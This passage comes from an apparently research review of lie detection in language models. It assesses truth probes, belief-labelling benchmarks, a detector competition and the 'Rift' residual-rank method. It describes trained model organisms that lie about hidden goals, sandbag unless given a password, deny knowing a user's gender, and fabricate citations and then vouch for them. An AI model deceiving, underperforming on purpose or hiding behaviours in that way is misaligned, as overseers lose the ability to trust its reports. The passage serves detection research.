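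Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag. This raised the belief rate further, but they acknowledge that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag. They needed evidence that didn't depend on what the model wrote.

For this they used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of the model into the words they push it towards. They counted how many of the top ten words were "false", "wrong", "mistaken" or similar, in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model had read the fact:

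| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | that fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | another model's false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | true | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | false | 0.013 |

The second row is the most useful for understanding the prompting result. When the original model reads a false fact in its prompt, its activations contain clear signs that it represents the fact as false. Slocum and colleagues' truth probe, however, labelled prompted falsehoods true. They used a larger model and more persuasive prompts, so the results aren't strictly contradictory, but one kind of readout could plausibly classify a claim as true while another classifies it as false. This is a concern for anyone using a single probe to check for sincerity.

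The low counts for the trained model are harder to interpret because training also lowered the count for false statements in the system prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Some of the drop therefore has nothing to do with believing the tag. Fitting a new lens to each trained model made no difference.

The count of falsity words also poorly predicted which facts the model would defend. Before reinforcement learning, the model still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, but it was no more likely to do so for facts with fewer falsity words (a rank correlation of 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the correlation was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.37). A lack of visible disbelief is therefore some evidence that the model believes a fact, but only weak evidence that it believes it firmly.

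Model size may also be a problem. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in the same way acted on about 90% of the facts, but mostly by following the tag. It acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that the older method made models more likely to accept made-up things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", as real. The original model put the probability that such things were real at under 1% on average, while models trained on one false fact put it at 34%. This matters for separating mistakes from inventions because a detector that reacts to unfamiliar names, as the Mistral-7B detector may have done with the Grinmoss Potion, could behave differently on these models than on a normal one.

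### Lie detectors and implanted beliefs

Truth probes and the Jacobian lens aren't lie detectors, and none of these experiments tested a contrastive honesty direction on an implanted fact. The closest test is in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), which compares two hostile versions of Mistral 7B, a "liar" and a "fanatic" whose training gave it a justification for its hostility. A probe for deceptive intent used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% and the honest original model 33%.

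We would expect this if the probe detects a conflict between what a model believes and what it is about to say, since the fanatic has no such conflict. But a probe that flags a third of an honest model's cases is far from usable, and believing that hostility is justified is quite different from believing that cakes bake at 450°F. The two models had also learned to write different things, which could affect their activations before they begin writing.

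Cooney and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which a model has an implanted belief and lies about it. One of their models learned to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. It used the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French for the user, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. As a control, they asked about things it really didn't know, such as the user's age. The detector had to flag "I don't know your gender" as a lie, but not "I don't know your age".

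Across seven types of model with hidden behaviours or beliefs, the detectors did much worse than on prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy of a probe modelled on one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to chance. A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had AUROCs of 0.75, so poorly chosen thresholds explain part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender lies with a prompt instead of training, the "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training made the lies harder to detect.

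That makes it hard to interpret a detector that doesn't flag a specially trained model's false statement. The model may believe the statement, or the detector may work badly on models trained this way. The cake model could help to tell these apart, if its belief proved firm enough. It should say 450°F and believe it when asked normally, and it might say 350°F when told to lie. A lie detector should flag only the true answer, 350°F, and a falsehood detector should flag only the false one, 450°F. A detector that has stopped working would treat both the same.

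## How researchers establish what a model believes

The cake test works only if the model really believes the 450°F figure, and other tests also depend on what the model believes. Researchers therefore need a belief label for each statement, which records what the model took to be true when it made the statement, as well as a check of whether the statement is true. They have to infer the belief label from indirect evidence.

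### What a wrong belief label does to a test

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia several times, and it always answers "Canberra". She then adds a convincing fake news report to the prompt, saying that the government has moved the capital to Sydney, and the model now answers "Sydney". If the report persuaded the model, this answer is an honest mistake. But if the researcher assumes that the model still believes its earlier answer, she will label the new one a lie. When a lie detector correctly does not flag it, she will record a missed lie.

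In a large test set, errors like this can change which detector looks best. Suppose that 100 answers labelled as lies are really 60 lies and 40 honest mistakes:

| Detector | Real lies flagged | Honest mistakes flagged | Apparent share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect lie detector | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% |
| Detector of all falsehoods | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100% |

A researcher who goes by the last column will choose the falsehood detector.

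### Asking again without pressure

Researchers usually label a model's belief by asking the same question when the model has no reason to lie, as Ren and colleagues do in the MASK benchmark. If the model gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure to lie, they treat the answer as a mistake rather than a lie.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to beliefs about the model itself and about the user. It counts a response as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes four of its sets:

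| Set | Situation | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The prompt tells the model to convince the user of something about itself, such as that it is human | A claim that contradicts what the model otherwise says about itself |
| Gender secret | Training has taught the model the user's gender and told it to keep this secret | Denying that it knows, although it uses the information in other conversations |
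| Harm-pressure choice | A multiple-choice question on biosecurity or cybersecurity comes with a sign that the user means harm | Abandoning the answer it gave to neutral versions |
| Harm-pressure knowledge | The user asks whether the model knows how to do something hazardous | Denying knowledge that it shows elsewhere |

A single neutral answer could be a guess, so researchers repeat the question. Von Klinski and colleagues ask five times, and one test in *Telling FIBS* uses only questions that the model answers the same way all ten times. If a model picks at random between two answers, the chance of five identical answers is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%, and the chance of ten is about 0.2%.

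Asking the same question repeatedly works less well when the model has a weak preference. A model that picks one answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving it ten times in a row. It will still give the other answer one time in ten later, even without any pressure, and a researcher testing the effect of pressure may count that as a lie.

Hopkins and colleagues ran into this problem with about 200,000 examples they collected from eight model families in 12 situations that encourage lying. At first, they labelled many answers by whether the model changed its answer under pressure. For instance, if a user hinted at a wrong answer and the model switched to it, they counted the switch as a lie told to please the user. But hints sometimes made models switch at random, away from the user's view as well as towards it. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with fuller information about each case, about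 a quarter changed. In a test of whether models favour their own earlier messages, 46% of the labels changed.

GPT-5's review could also have introduced errors. It was instructed to call an answer a lie if it conflicted with the task's official answer, but not to count honest mistakes as lies. To follow both rules, GPT-5 had to judge what the model believed. It agreed with a human annotator on 80% of the factual cases from MASK, but the comparison had only ten examples.

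The questions and their official answers can also be faulty. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the question bank behind the harm-pressure sets. It classified 20% of the official answers as wrong and another 10% of the questions as having several right answers or none. For the answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers.

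A belief label can be right even when the official answer is wrong. A model that consistently gives a false official answer and drops it only under pressure has probably lied. Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem, because a model may switch between two answers it finds equally defensible. If every disputed label were wrong, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, probes trained and tested on the harm-pressure choices of a Mistral model reached AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.82 at the two depths tested, compared with 1.00 on the convincing game and the gender secret. Wrong labels could explain some of that gap, although the lies may also be harder to detect.

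### Evidence from the conversation and from training

Researchers can label some falsehoods as knowing without questioning the model. If a tool has just reported that a software test failed, and the model tells the user that it passed, the conversation shows that the model had the right information. *Telling FIBS* calls this a contextual falsehood, and calls a knowing falsehood introspective if the conversation doesn't reveal it, such as when a model denies having a secret goal.

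Contextual labels don't depend on the model, so researchers can label a conversation once and reuse it with other models. *Telling FIBS* describes a training set of 163,016 conversations, most of them made by adding a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to conversations from existing datasets. The answer to that question is false if it is "No" after a truthful reply or "Yes" after a deceptive one. Based on a check by another model, the labels have an estimated error rate of 0.74%.

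That rate measures how well the labels fit the conversations. It doesn't show that the model under study holds the matching belief, and other models wrote nearly all of the text. A model may also overlook a fact in its prompt or reject it. If a prompt states that Sydney is Australia's capital and the model answers "Canberra", applying the context rule mechanically would label that answer a lie. Cooney and colleagues warn that a prompt may fail to instil a belief the model finds implausible. The falsity words that Sutradhar and Roger found in Qwen's activations suggest that this happens.

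Researchers can also infer belief from training. A large model has almost certainly learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and researchers can add new beliefs by training a model on invented documents. This inference fails if the model can do what the training rewards without holding the belief. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model might work out the right answer and avoid it, or it might have learned that Alice's name calls for a different answer, and researchers can't tell which from its training.

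### Can a belief label survive a change of context?

All these methods assume that a model has beliefs to find. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. They consider it an open empirical question whether a given model does this, but they doubt that existing probes can settle it. The two methods they tested failed after simple changes to the statements, such as negation, and a more accurate probe might still detect a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed, rather than truth itself.

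Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does lets us predict its behaviour. With an animal, we can usually guess what it wants and infer what it believes from what it does. A dog that runs to a cupboard at dinner time probably wants food and believes there is some inside. This is harder with a chatbot, because we don't know what it wants, if anything, and almost all it does is make more statements.

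This makes it risky to reuse a belief label from one conversation in another. A researcher who uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes has to assume that the belief stays the same under pressure, which it doesn't in the fake news example. She could ask again during the pressured conversation, but a model that is lying there will probably keep lying. She can reduce the problem by using pressure that gives the model a motive to lie but no evidence about the fact in question, such as an order to protect the reputation of a company whose software failed.

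Researchers can also avoid the problem by asking the model about itself. In one test, *Telling FIBS* took questions on which the model had chosen the same option ten times and added an answer key that pointed to a different option. Because the model might come to believe the key, the researchers tested their probes on a follow-up question, which asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. "Yes" is probably false whatever the model now believes about the original question. From the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model upwards, their most flexible probe scored close to the maximum.

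"Yes" is a lie, though, only if the model knows that the key changed its answer. Hopkins and colleagues doubt that models had this kind of knowledge in a similar test, in which a star marked the supposedly right option. Models chose the starred option and then gave a reason that didn't mention the star. The researchers had labelled these explanations as lies, but suggest that the model may have no access to the cause of its choice and may be inventing a plausible one instead of lying.

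Smith and colleagues also argue that a falsehood may be a reflex. They compare the model to a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. The owner wrongly concludes that the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may have no idea what the owner thinks. One way to test this is to see whether the dog stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can likewise change a prompt so that a falsehood no longer serves any purpose, and see whether the model still produces it.

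*Liars' Bench* defines lies by belief alone, which answers part of this objection because researchers no longer have to show that the model planned to mislead anyone. They still have to show that it believed its statement was false, and a reflex may involve no belief about whether the statement is true.

Role-play is harder to deal with. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and adrenaline, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of whoever wrote such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. MASK would label the reply dishonest. But if Gemini took the prompt as a request for fiction, it wasn't asserting anything,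 and if it had adopted the agent's view of the world, the lie was the agent's, and the agent's beliefs are even harder to establish than the model's.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's "default belief", which is what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This gives every answer a clear label, but it assumes from the start that the ordinary assistant's belief is the one that counts.

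A correct belief label isn't enough to identify a lie if the model isn't really asserting the falsehood. An early version of the harm-pressure questions told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter that contradicted its belief, but then revealed the deception by explaining that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

### Checking beliefs in written reasoning

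Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning may reveal what they believe. Smith and colleagues consider this sound evidence for current models, but warn that future ones may keep their deception out of it. Cooney and colleagues based their own tests on written reasoning after surveying seven families of model organisms that anyone can download:

| Family | What training taught the model | Main evidence of belief |
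|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | To perform badly unless the prompt contains a password | Performance changes with the password |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | To imitate a weaker model unless it sees a password | Performance changes with the password |
| AuditBench | To show one of 14 hidden behaviours and deny it | The behaviour is strong enough |
| Taboo | To hint at a secret word without saying it | The hints identify a word that was never in the training data |
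| Secret Side Constraint | To follow an encoded instruction while denying that it can decode it | It follows the instruction, though the decoded text was never in the training data |
| Soft-Trigger | To do worse when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | It reacts to new phrases of the same kind |
| Gender Secret | To assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | It uses the gender in new situations |

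Most of these models could behave as trained without holding the belief they supposedly lie about. The Sandbagging Auditing Games models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose), according to their developers. The evidence of belief was strongest for Gender Secret, but when Cooney and colleagues tested the original version that was supposed to treat users as women, it treated them as men 23% of the time.

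A model may also be unaware of its own behaviour. Many of these organisms are modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours, it confessed to having them in 17.5–20% of its answers, although nobody had trained it to have any. The rate was at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If Llama is this unreliable about itself, an organism built on it might sincerely deny a hidden behaviour. That would be an honest mistake, which a lie detector should not flag.

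Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms, using seven hidden behaviours and two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each:

1. They wrote a prompt that described the hidden behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its answers.
2. They had Claude write about 2,000 questions, some of which called for the behaviour and some of which didn't, and mixed in ordinary trivia.
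3. They ran the Qwen model with the prompt, and had GPT-5.5 make small edits to its reasoning and answers for consistency.
4. They removed the prompt and trained the model on the edited text.

One of the organisms fabricates citations when asked about AI safety but answers questions on other subjects normally. It reasons that its policy is to invent sources so that its answer is more compelling, then comes up with realistic papers and cites them as genuine. If the user asks whether the papers exist, it reasons that it invented them but answers that they are real.

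An ordinary model might produce the same citations by guessing and then vouch for them because it can't tell that they are false. That would be a hallucination followed by an honest mistake. If the organism's reasoning reflects what it believes, its citations and its denial are both knowing lies.

To check this, Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. But the models had learned to write that reasoning in training, so they could have been producing it by reflex. The researchers therefore gave some of them new tasks in which the belief mattered only indirectly. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases when built on the older Qwen model and 78% when built on the newer one. Models trained to underperform in maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions, including one posed as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The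 researchers don't report this test for the citation model, so the evidence for its belief comes mainly from its reasoning.

### How the detectors did

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. Two were probes. The third, a method from Pacchiardi and colleagues, used the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer.

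The researchers first tested the detectors on prompted lies. They gave each model trivia questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability. Some prompts involved role-play, so the researchers treat these results mainly as a way to compare detectors.

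On the trained organisms, the detector based on unrelated questions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. The two probes scored 0.52 and 0.65, and the judge scored 0.82.

The way the researchers chose the lies helped the judge. Suppose an organism tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals the contrary belief in 60 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 54 of those and none of the other 40, while a probe catches half of each group:

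| Detector | All 100 lies | The 60 lies with revealing reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 54% | 90% |
| Probe | 50% | 50% |

The two are about equally good on the full set of lies. The judge appears far better on only the 60 lies whose reasoning confirms the belief, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that its strong performance is partly an artefact of this selection.

Some of this circularity is hard to avoid because researchers can establish that a model lied only by showing that it believed its statement was false, and any method that can show this is already a kind of lie detector. Their test sets can therefore include only lies that at least one method can detect. They would omit a model that never revealed its belief in any setting, which may be the kind of model auditors have most reason to worry about.

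Better probes have since reversed much of the earlier drop in performance. *Telling FIBS* reports AUROCs above 0.90 on four of the seven hidden behaviours and AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender secrets. The researchers hid the reasoning from the probes but kept only lies that a judge had flagged from that reasoning, so these results also don't cover lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

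The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on the model that underperforms in maths. The *Telling FIBS* team suspects that the belief label is wrong and that the model doesn't always believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which may have made the model aware of its habit or made the probe's task easier. The team also used activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations. Such outside evidence is important because a researcher who blames the label whenever a probe disagrees with it could never discover that the probe was wrong.

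### Censored models as natural liars

Researchers can run tests on models from Chinese developers without first training them to lie, because ordinary training already leads these models to censor politically sensitive subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which the researchers take as a sign of suppressed knowledge.

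An experiment with the smaller model supports this. Across ten attempts per question, it revealed 26% of the relevant facts before training and 73% after training on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects. The examples couldn't have taught it the facts, so it must have known many of them already.

However, the researchers labelled individual answers by their accuracy. An answer counted as untruthful if it scored no more than 50 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness and mentioned no more than half of the relevant facts. Some of these answers could be honest mistakes. Even after the honesty training, the model still left out 27% of the facts, and it may never have learned some of them. A vague answer could also count as untruthful without containing a lie.

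The best evidence of belief came from asking the models to judge their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored model classified it almost as accurately as an uncensored model did, so it seems to have recognized many of its falsehoods. Asking it directly whether it had said anything inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so whether it confessed would be a poor label for what it believed.

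*Telling FIBS* tested six models on the same 90 questions, and its probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest. It included only answers that a judge from another developer rated almost certainly false or almost certainly true. This removes borderline cases, but the labels still describe only whether each answer is accurate. A probe that responded to falsehood, or to the style of official statements, might score as well as one that responded to lying.

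### What a fact-checker can achieve

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs ran *Aletheia's Quest*, a month-long competition to build lie detectors for models that had been induced to lie in various ways. Nineteen teams submitted detectors. The organizers labeled what each model believed by questioning it repeatedly without pressure, as in *Liars' Bench*. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, published an account of its methods.

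EleutherAI's main detector used Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model than those under test, as a judge, and did not use activations. The judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then broke the reply into claims and assessed them. This gave an average AUROC of 0.926 on the validation data. Adding signals from inside the suspect model raised it to 0.945. Another team beat both scores on the last day, with about 0.95 and 0.97. The organizers' own probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64. EleutherAI later examined five linear probes, and each gave reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

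The judge mostly checked facts. It was instructed to flag a reply if "ANY single claim is confidently stated yet false", so it would also flag an honest mistake if it could recognize the error. Its high score suggests that most of the false answers in the validation data were lies, although EleutherAI didn't know exactly what the data contained.

Fact-checking may also work because models tend to be able to answer the same questions. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. It then paired all 120 with the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer, which was a lie for the first 60 and honest for the rest. Three judges separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer each question separated them better, with an AUROC of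 about 0.82. When one of the two models couldn't answer a question, the other couldn't either about 96% of the time.

A benchmark can distinguish a lie detector from a fact-checker only if it includes questions that the judge can answer but the suspect model gets wrong while believing its answer. If models don't know many of the same facts, such questions will be rare unless researchers look for them or create them by training a false belief into the suspect model alone.

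## The same wrong answer, with and without knowledge of the right one

One way to test whether a detector identifies lies or just false statements is to compare two models that give the same wrong answer when only one of them knows the right one. Nyoma (2026) built such a pair in *Rift* and reported that the two models' activations differ sharply.

### Conflict, falsity and uncertainty

The comparison is based on the idea that a lying model asserts a statement it represents as false. *Telling FIBS* formally defines a response in context C as containing a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement s for which Bel(¬s | C), meaning that the model believes in that context that s is false.

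Conflict between a model's statement and its belief is different from both falsity and uncertainty. Suppose three models write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they put the probability that this is true at 2%, 50% and 98%. All three statements are false. The model at 50% is the most uncertain, but only the model at 2% is asserting something it believes to be false.

A detector that measures uncertainty about the next word could still catch many lies, because a model that is sure Australia's capital is Canberra may spread its probability over several other cities when it lies.

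Storing the right answer isn't enough to create a conflict either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under at least one tested condition, such as a different phrasing of the question. The model may still fail to recall that answer under another condition, as in the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

### An honest model and two liars

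Nyoma started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in versions with 117 million and 345 million parameters. He used simple questions with one-phrase answers, 25 for training and 20 held out, and set up three conditions:

- **Honest:** a model trained to answer correctly, except when a trigger word comes before the question. Here there is no trigger, so it gives the right answer.
- **Knowing liar:** the same model with the trigger, which makes it give a wrong answer.
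- **Naive liar:** a separate copy of GPT-2, trained only on the questions paired with the wrong answers. It never sees the trigger.

The knowing liar's answers, unlike those in the honest condition, are both false and in conflict with what the model has learned. A detector of falsehood alone would therefore separate the two conditions perfectly. Comparing the two liars is more informative because both give wrong answers but, if the design works, only one has learned the right answer.

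### Residual rank

Nyoma's measure is called residual rank. The idea is that a model holding both a truth and a falsehood has more going on in its activations, so a few directions summarize them less well. The calculation has four steps:

1. At each layer, stack the activations of all the tokens into a matrix H, with one row per token.
2. Find the matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Each one measures how much of the matrix lies along one of its main directions.
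3. Work out what share of the total falls outside the eight largest: RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).
4. Average the result over the layers.

If we keep the top two directions instead of eight, for example, singular values of 6, 3 and 1 give a residual rank of 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. Values of 4, 3 and 3 give 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, because the activations are spread more evenly.

Nyoma compares two runs of a model on the same question, one honest and one deceptive, and identifies the run with the higher residual rank as the lie. He calls this method label-free because it involves no training on labelled lies. But it requires knowing that exactly one of the two runs is a lie, which an auditor with a single suspicious answer doesn't know.

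### The results

Nyoma also tested three ordinary chat models without any further training: two Qwen2.5 models and Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. He told them to play a story in which a certain fact was wrong and to stay in character, then kept the questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly and wrongly in the story. For the smallest model, this left 18 of 30. The table gives the average residual ranks and the number of pairs in which the lie scored higher than the honest answer:

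| Model | Honest | Lie | Naive liar | Hallucination | Lie higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 | not tested | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 | not tested | 25 of 25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | not tested | 0.208 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | not tested | 0.227 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | not tested | 0.198 | 34 of 34 |

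In GPT-2, the knowing liar's residual rank was more than twice the naive liar's. The score identified the lie in every pair for every model. Nyoma describes the 25 GPT-2 pairs as held-out questions, but only 20 questions were held out, so the 25 may be the training questions.

A second measure separated the two liars. Nyoma used a logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into the word the model would write if it stopped there. Nyoma then counted how many different words ranked first across the upper layers. The count was higher for the knowing liar and distinguished it from the naive liar with an AUROC of 0.97 in GPT-2 small.

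### The trigger word

Prompt length is a simpler explanation for these results. The knowing liar's prompt contains the trigger and the naive liar's doesn't, and residual rank depends on how many tokens the prompt has.

With one row per token, the activation matrix for an 11-token question has at most 11 singular values, so at most three fall outside the top eight. If the trigger added three tokens, and the activations were all orthogonal and the same length, the residual rank would rise from 3/11, or 0.27, to 6/14, or 0.43, whether or not the model was lying. Real activations are less uniform than this, but with questions this short, a few extra tokens could still change the residual rank a lot.

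The GPT-2 figures fit this explanation. The honest model and the naive liar have almost the same residual rank, and neither has the trigger in its prompt. Only the condition with the trigger has a high score. The conflict account also predicts this pattern, so the figures don't favor either explanation.

*Rift* doesn't include a fairer control, a naive liar that is also trained with the trigger. For instance, Nyoma could have trained a model to answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France and "Marseille" when the trigger comes first. This model would get the same prompts as the knowing liar and would also switch between two answers, but neither answer would be true. If its residual rank doubled as well, the score would be detecting the trigger or the switch.

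### How far the length control goes

The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones because they contained the story instruction, so Nyoma used Qwen2.5-1.5B to test whether length affected the scores. He padded the honest prompts for 20 geography questions with repetitions of "Note:" until the token counts matched. This raised the average score for honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies, and the lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs.

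So length accounted for about a quarter of the gap. The prompt could still explain the rest, because the story instruction is made of varied words while the padding repeats one. In the idealized example above, adding three varied tokens raises the residual rank from 0.27 to 0.43, but adding three copies of a token already present lowers it slightly, to 0.25, because the copies add no new direction. A better control would be a story instruction of about the same length that leaves the facts as they are, but Nyoma didn't test one.

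He also didn't apply the length control to the two GPT-2 liars, which the main claim depends on. There is no clean length control for Phi-3 either, although it had the most impressive separation. He padded prompts in a different experiment, which used trained probes, but Phi-3 reacted so strongly to the padding that he couldn't distinguish the effect of length from the effect of the filler.

### Lies the model made up itself

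The bluffing game comes closer to a fair comparison. Nyoma told a model that it knew the answer but that, to win, it had to make the user believe something false. The model chose the falsehood itself. In the control version, the model had to help a teammate. The two prompts were nearly the same length. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of 35 questions and Phi-3 on 11 of 35, and every lie scored higher than the matching cooperative answer.

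This rules out the possibility that the score only detects a false answer supplied in the prompt. But the two prompts still ask for different things, and in the pairs Nyoma kept, the request to mislead always comes with a lie, so the pairs can't show whether the score detects the lie or the request. Jayabahu describes a similar ambiguity for truth probes. The data from the game may already include a good test, in the questions Nyoma dropped because the models didn't lie. Any truthful answers the models gave despite the instruction to bluff should look like the cooperative ones if the score detects lying, and like the lies if it detects the instruction.

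Telling the models to sound natural and avoid suspicion didn't hide the lies. It raised the residual rank, but it also made the prompt longer, so Nyoma doesn't claim that concealment caused the increase.

He got mixed evidence from linear probes on the same kinds of lie. Probes trained on story lies and tested on bluffing lies from the same model family, or the reverse, had an average AUROC of 0.87, which fell to 0.82 when the model family also changed. The wording of one template can't easily explain this transfer, though both templates ask for a falsehood. Adding the difference between lies and honest answers to a model's activations produced no plausible lie in eight attempts. At high strength it produced nonsense, such as "Harmony" for a question about Mercury.

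### Does only one of the liars know the truth?

The two GPT-2 liars also have different weights, since Nyoma trained them separately on different data. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows why this could matter. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, an honest one on right answers and a dishonest one on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the two versions almost perfectly. She then trained two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes separated those with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00.

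Almost any two separately trained models may therefore be distinguishable. In her experiment, the honesty direction overlapped very little with the direction for this training "fingerprint", so the fingerprint probably wasn't the whole explanation. But the honesty direction's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when she reworded the questions, which suggests that the direction depended heavily on their phrasing.

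This is probably a smaller problem for *Rift* than the trigger is. Residual rank isn't a probe trained to tell two models apart, and the naive liar scored almost the same as the honest model despite having different weights. Nyoma could have trained several naive liars on different sets of wrong answers to measure how much the score varies for reasons unrelated to lying. He repeated the comparison of honest answers and lies with three random seeds, but this doesn't test the effect of different training data.

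Nyoma's claim that the naive liar has "no internal truth" is less clear. GPT-2 was pretrained on a lot of web text, and his brief training on wrong answers may not have erased what it had learned. Zolfaghari makes no claim about whether her dishonest models retain the right answers, which seems wise. Testing the naive liar indirectly on the same facts would help, but *Rift* reports no such test.

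The knowing liar has the opposite problem, because training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it holds the contrary belief. With the trigger present, the GPT-2 small liar still answered an average of 7.7 of the 20 held-out questions correctly. It apparently wasn't lying on the ones it got right, yet the averages in the table come from held-out questions. Nyoma also looked for the suppressed truth in the middle layers with the logit lens and recovered it only 5–15% of the time. He thinks the lens works poorly on GPT-2, which may be right, but he still didn't observe the conflict itself.

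### What the small samples can establish

Random guessing would get all 18 pairs right about once in 260,000 tries, so chance isn't a plausible explanation for the perfect results. But all 40 of the Qwen2.5-7B story lies come from one kind of instruction, and asking 4,000 questions with the same instruction wouldn't show whether the score works without it. Always picking the run with the longer prompt would also have got every GPT-2 and story pair right.

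Nyoma used social pressure to try to get Qwen to lie without being told to, but this worked on only 1 of 27 questions. All the models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and he lists larger ones as future work.

No independent replication of *Rift* (Harmonic Labs, 2026) appears to have been published by early December 2026. Replicating it would take little effort, since its release page gives the whole calculation in a few lines of code and GPT-2 runs on an ordinary computer.

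### Lies against hallucinations

The ordinary chat models had no naive liar for comparison, so the evidence that their scores reflect conflict rather than falsity comes from comparing lies with hallucinations. On Phi-3, every lie scored higher than every hallucination (AUROC 1.0). On Qwen2.5-7B, lies averaged 0.279 and hallucinations 0.227.

Hallucinations also scored above honest answers on all three models. On the smallest, they averaged 0.208, against 0.176 for the honest answers in that comparison, and Nyoma concludes that the score there partly reflects uncertainty. This isn't surprising, since *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses a related measure to detect hallucinations, on the reasoning that vectors spread over more directions represent more possible meanings. Its matrices differ from Nyoma's, but both measures rise as the singular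 values become more even.

Nyoma suggests that the confusion with uncertainty fades in more capable models, but this is hard to judge from three models in two families. The lies and hallucinations also came from different questions, and only the lies had the story instruction. The experiment lacks a control that puts the questions that made the model hallucinate into the same kind of story prompt. If the answers scored as high as the lies, the instruction would explain the difference.

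Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, set out to separate lying from hallucination and ran into much the same difficulty. They define the two by the model's chance of giving a wrong answer:

- P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth), when the model simply answers the question;
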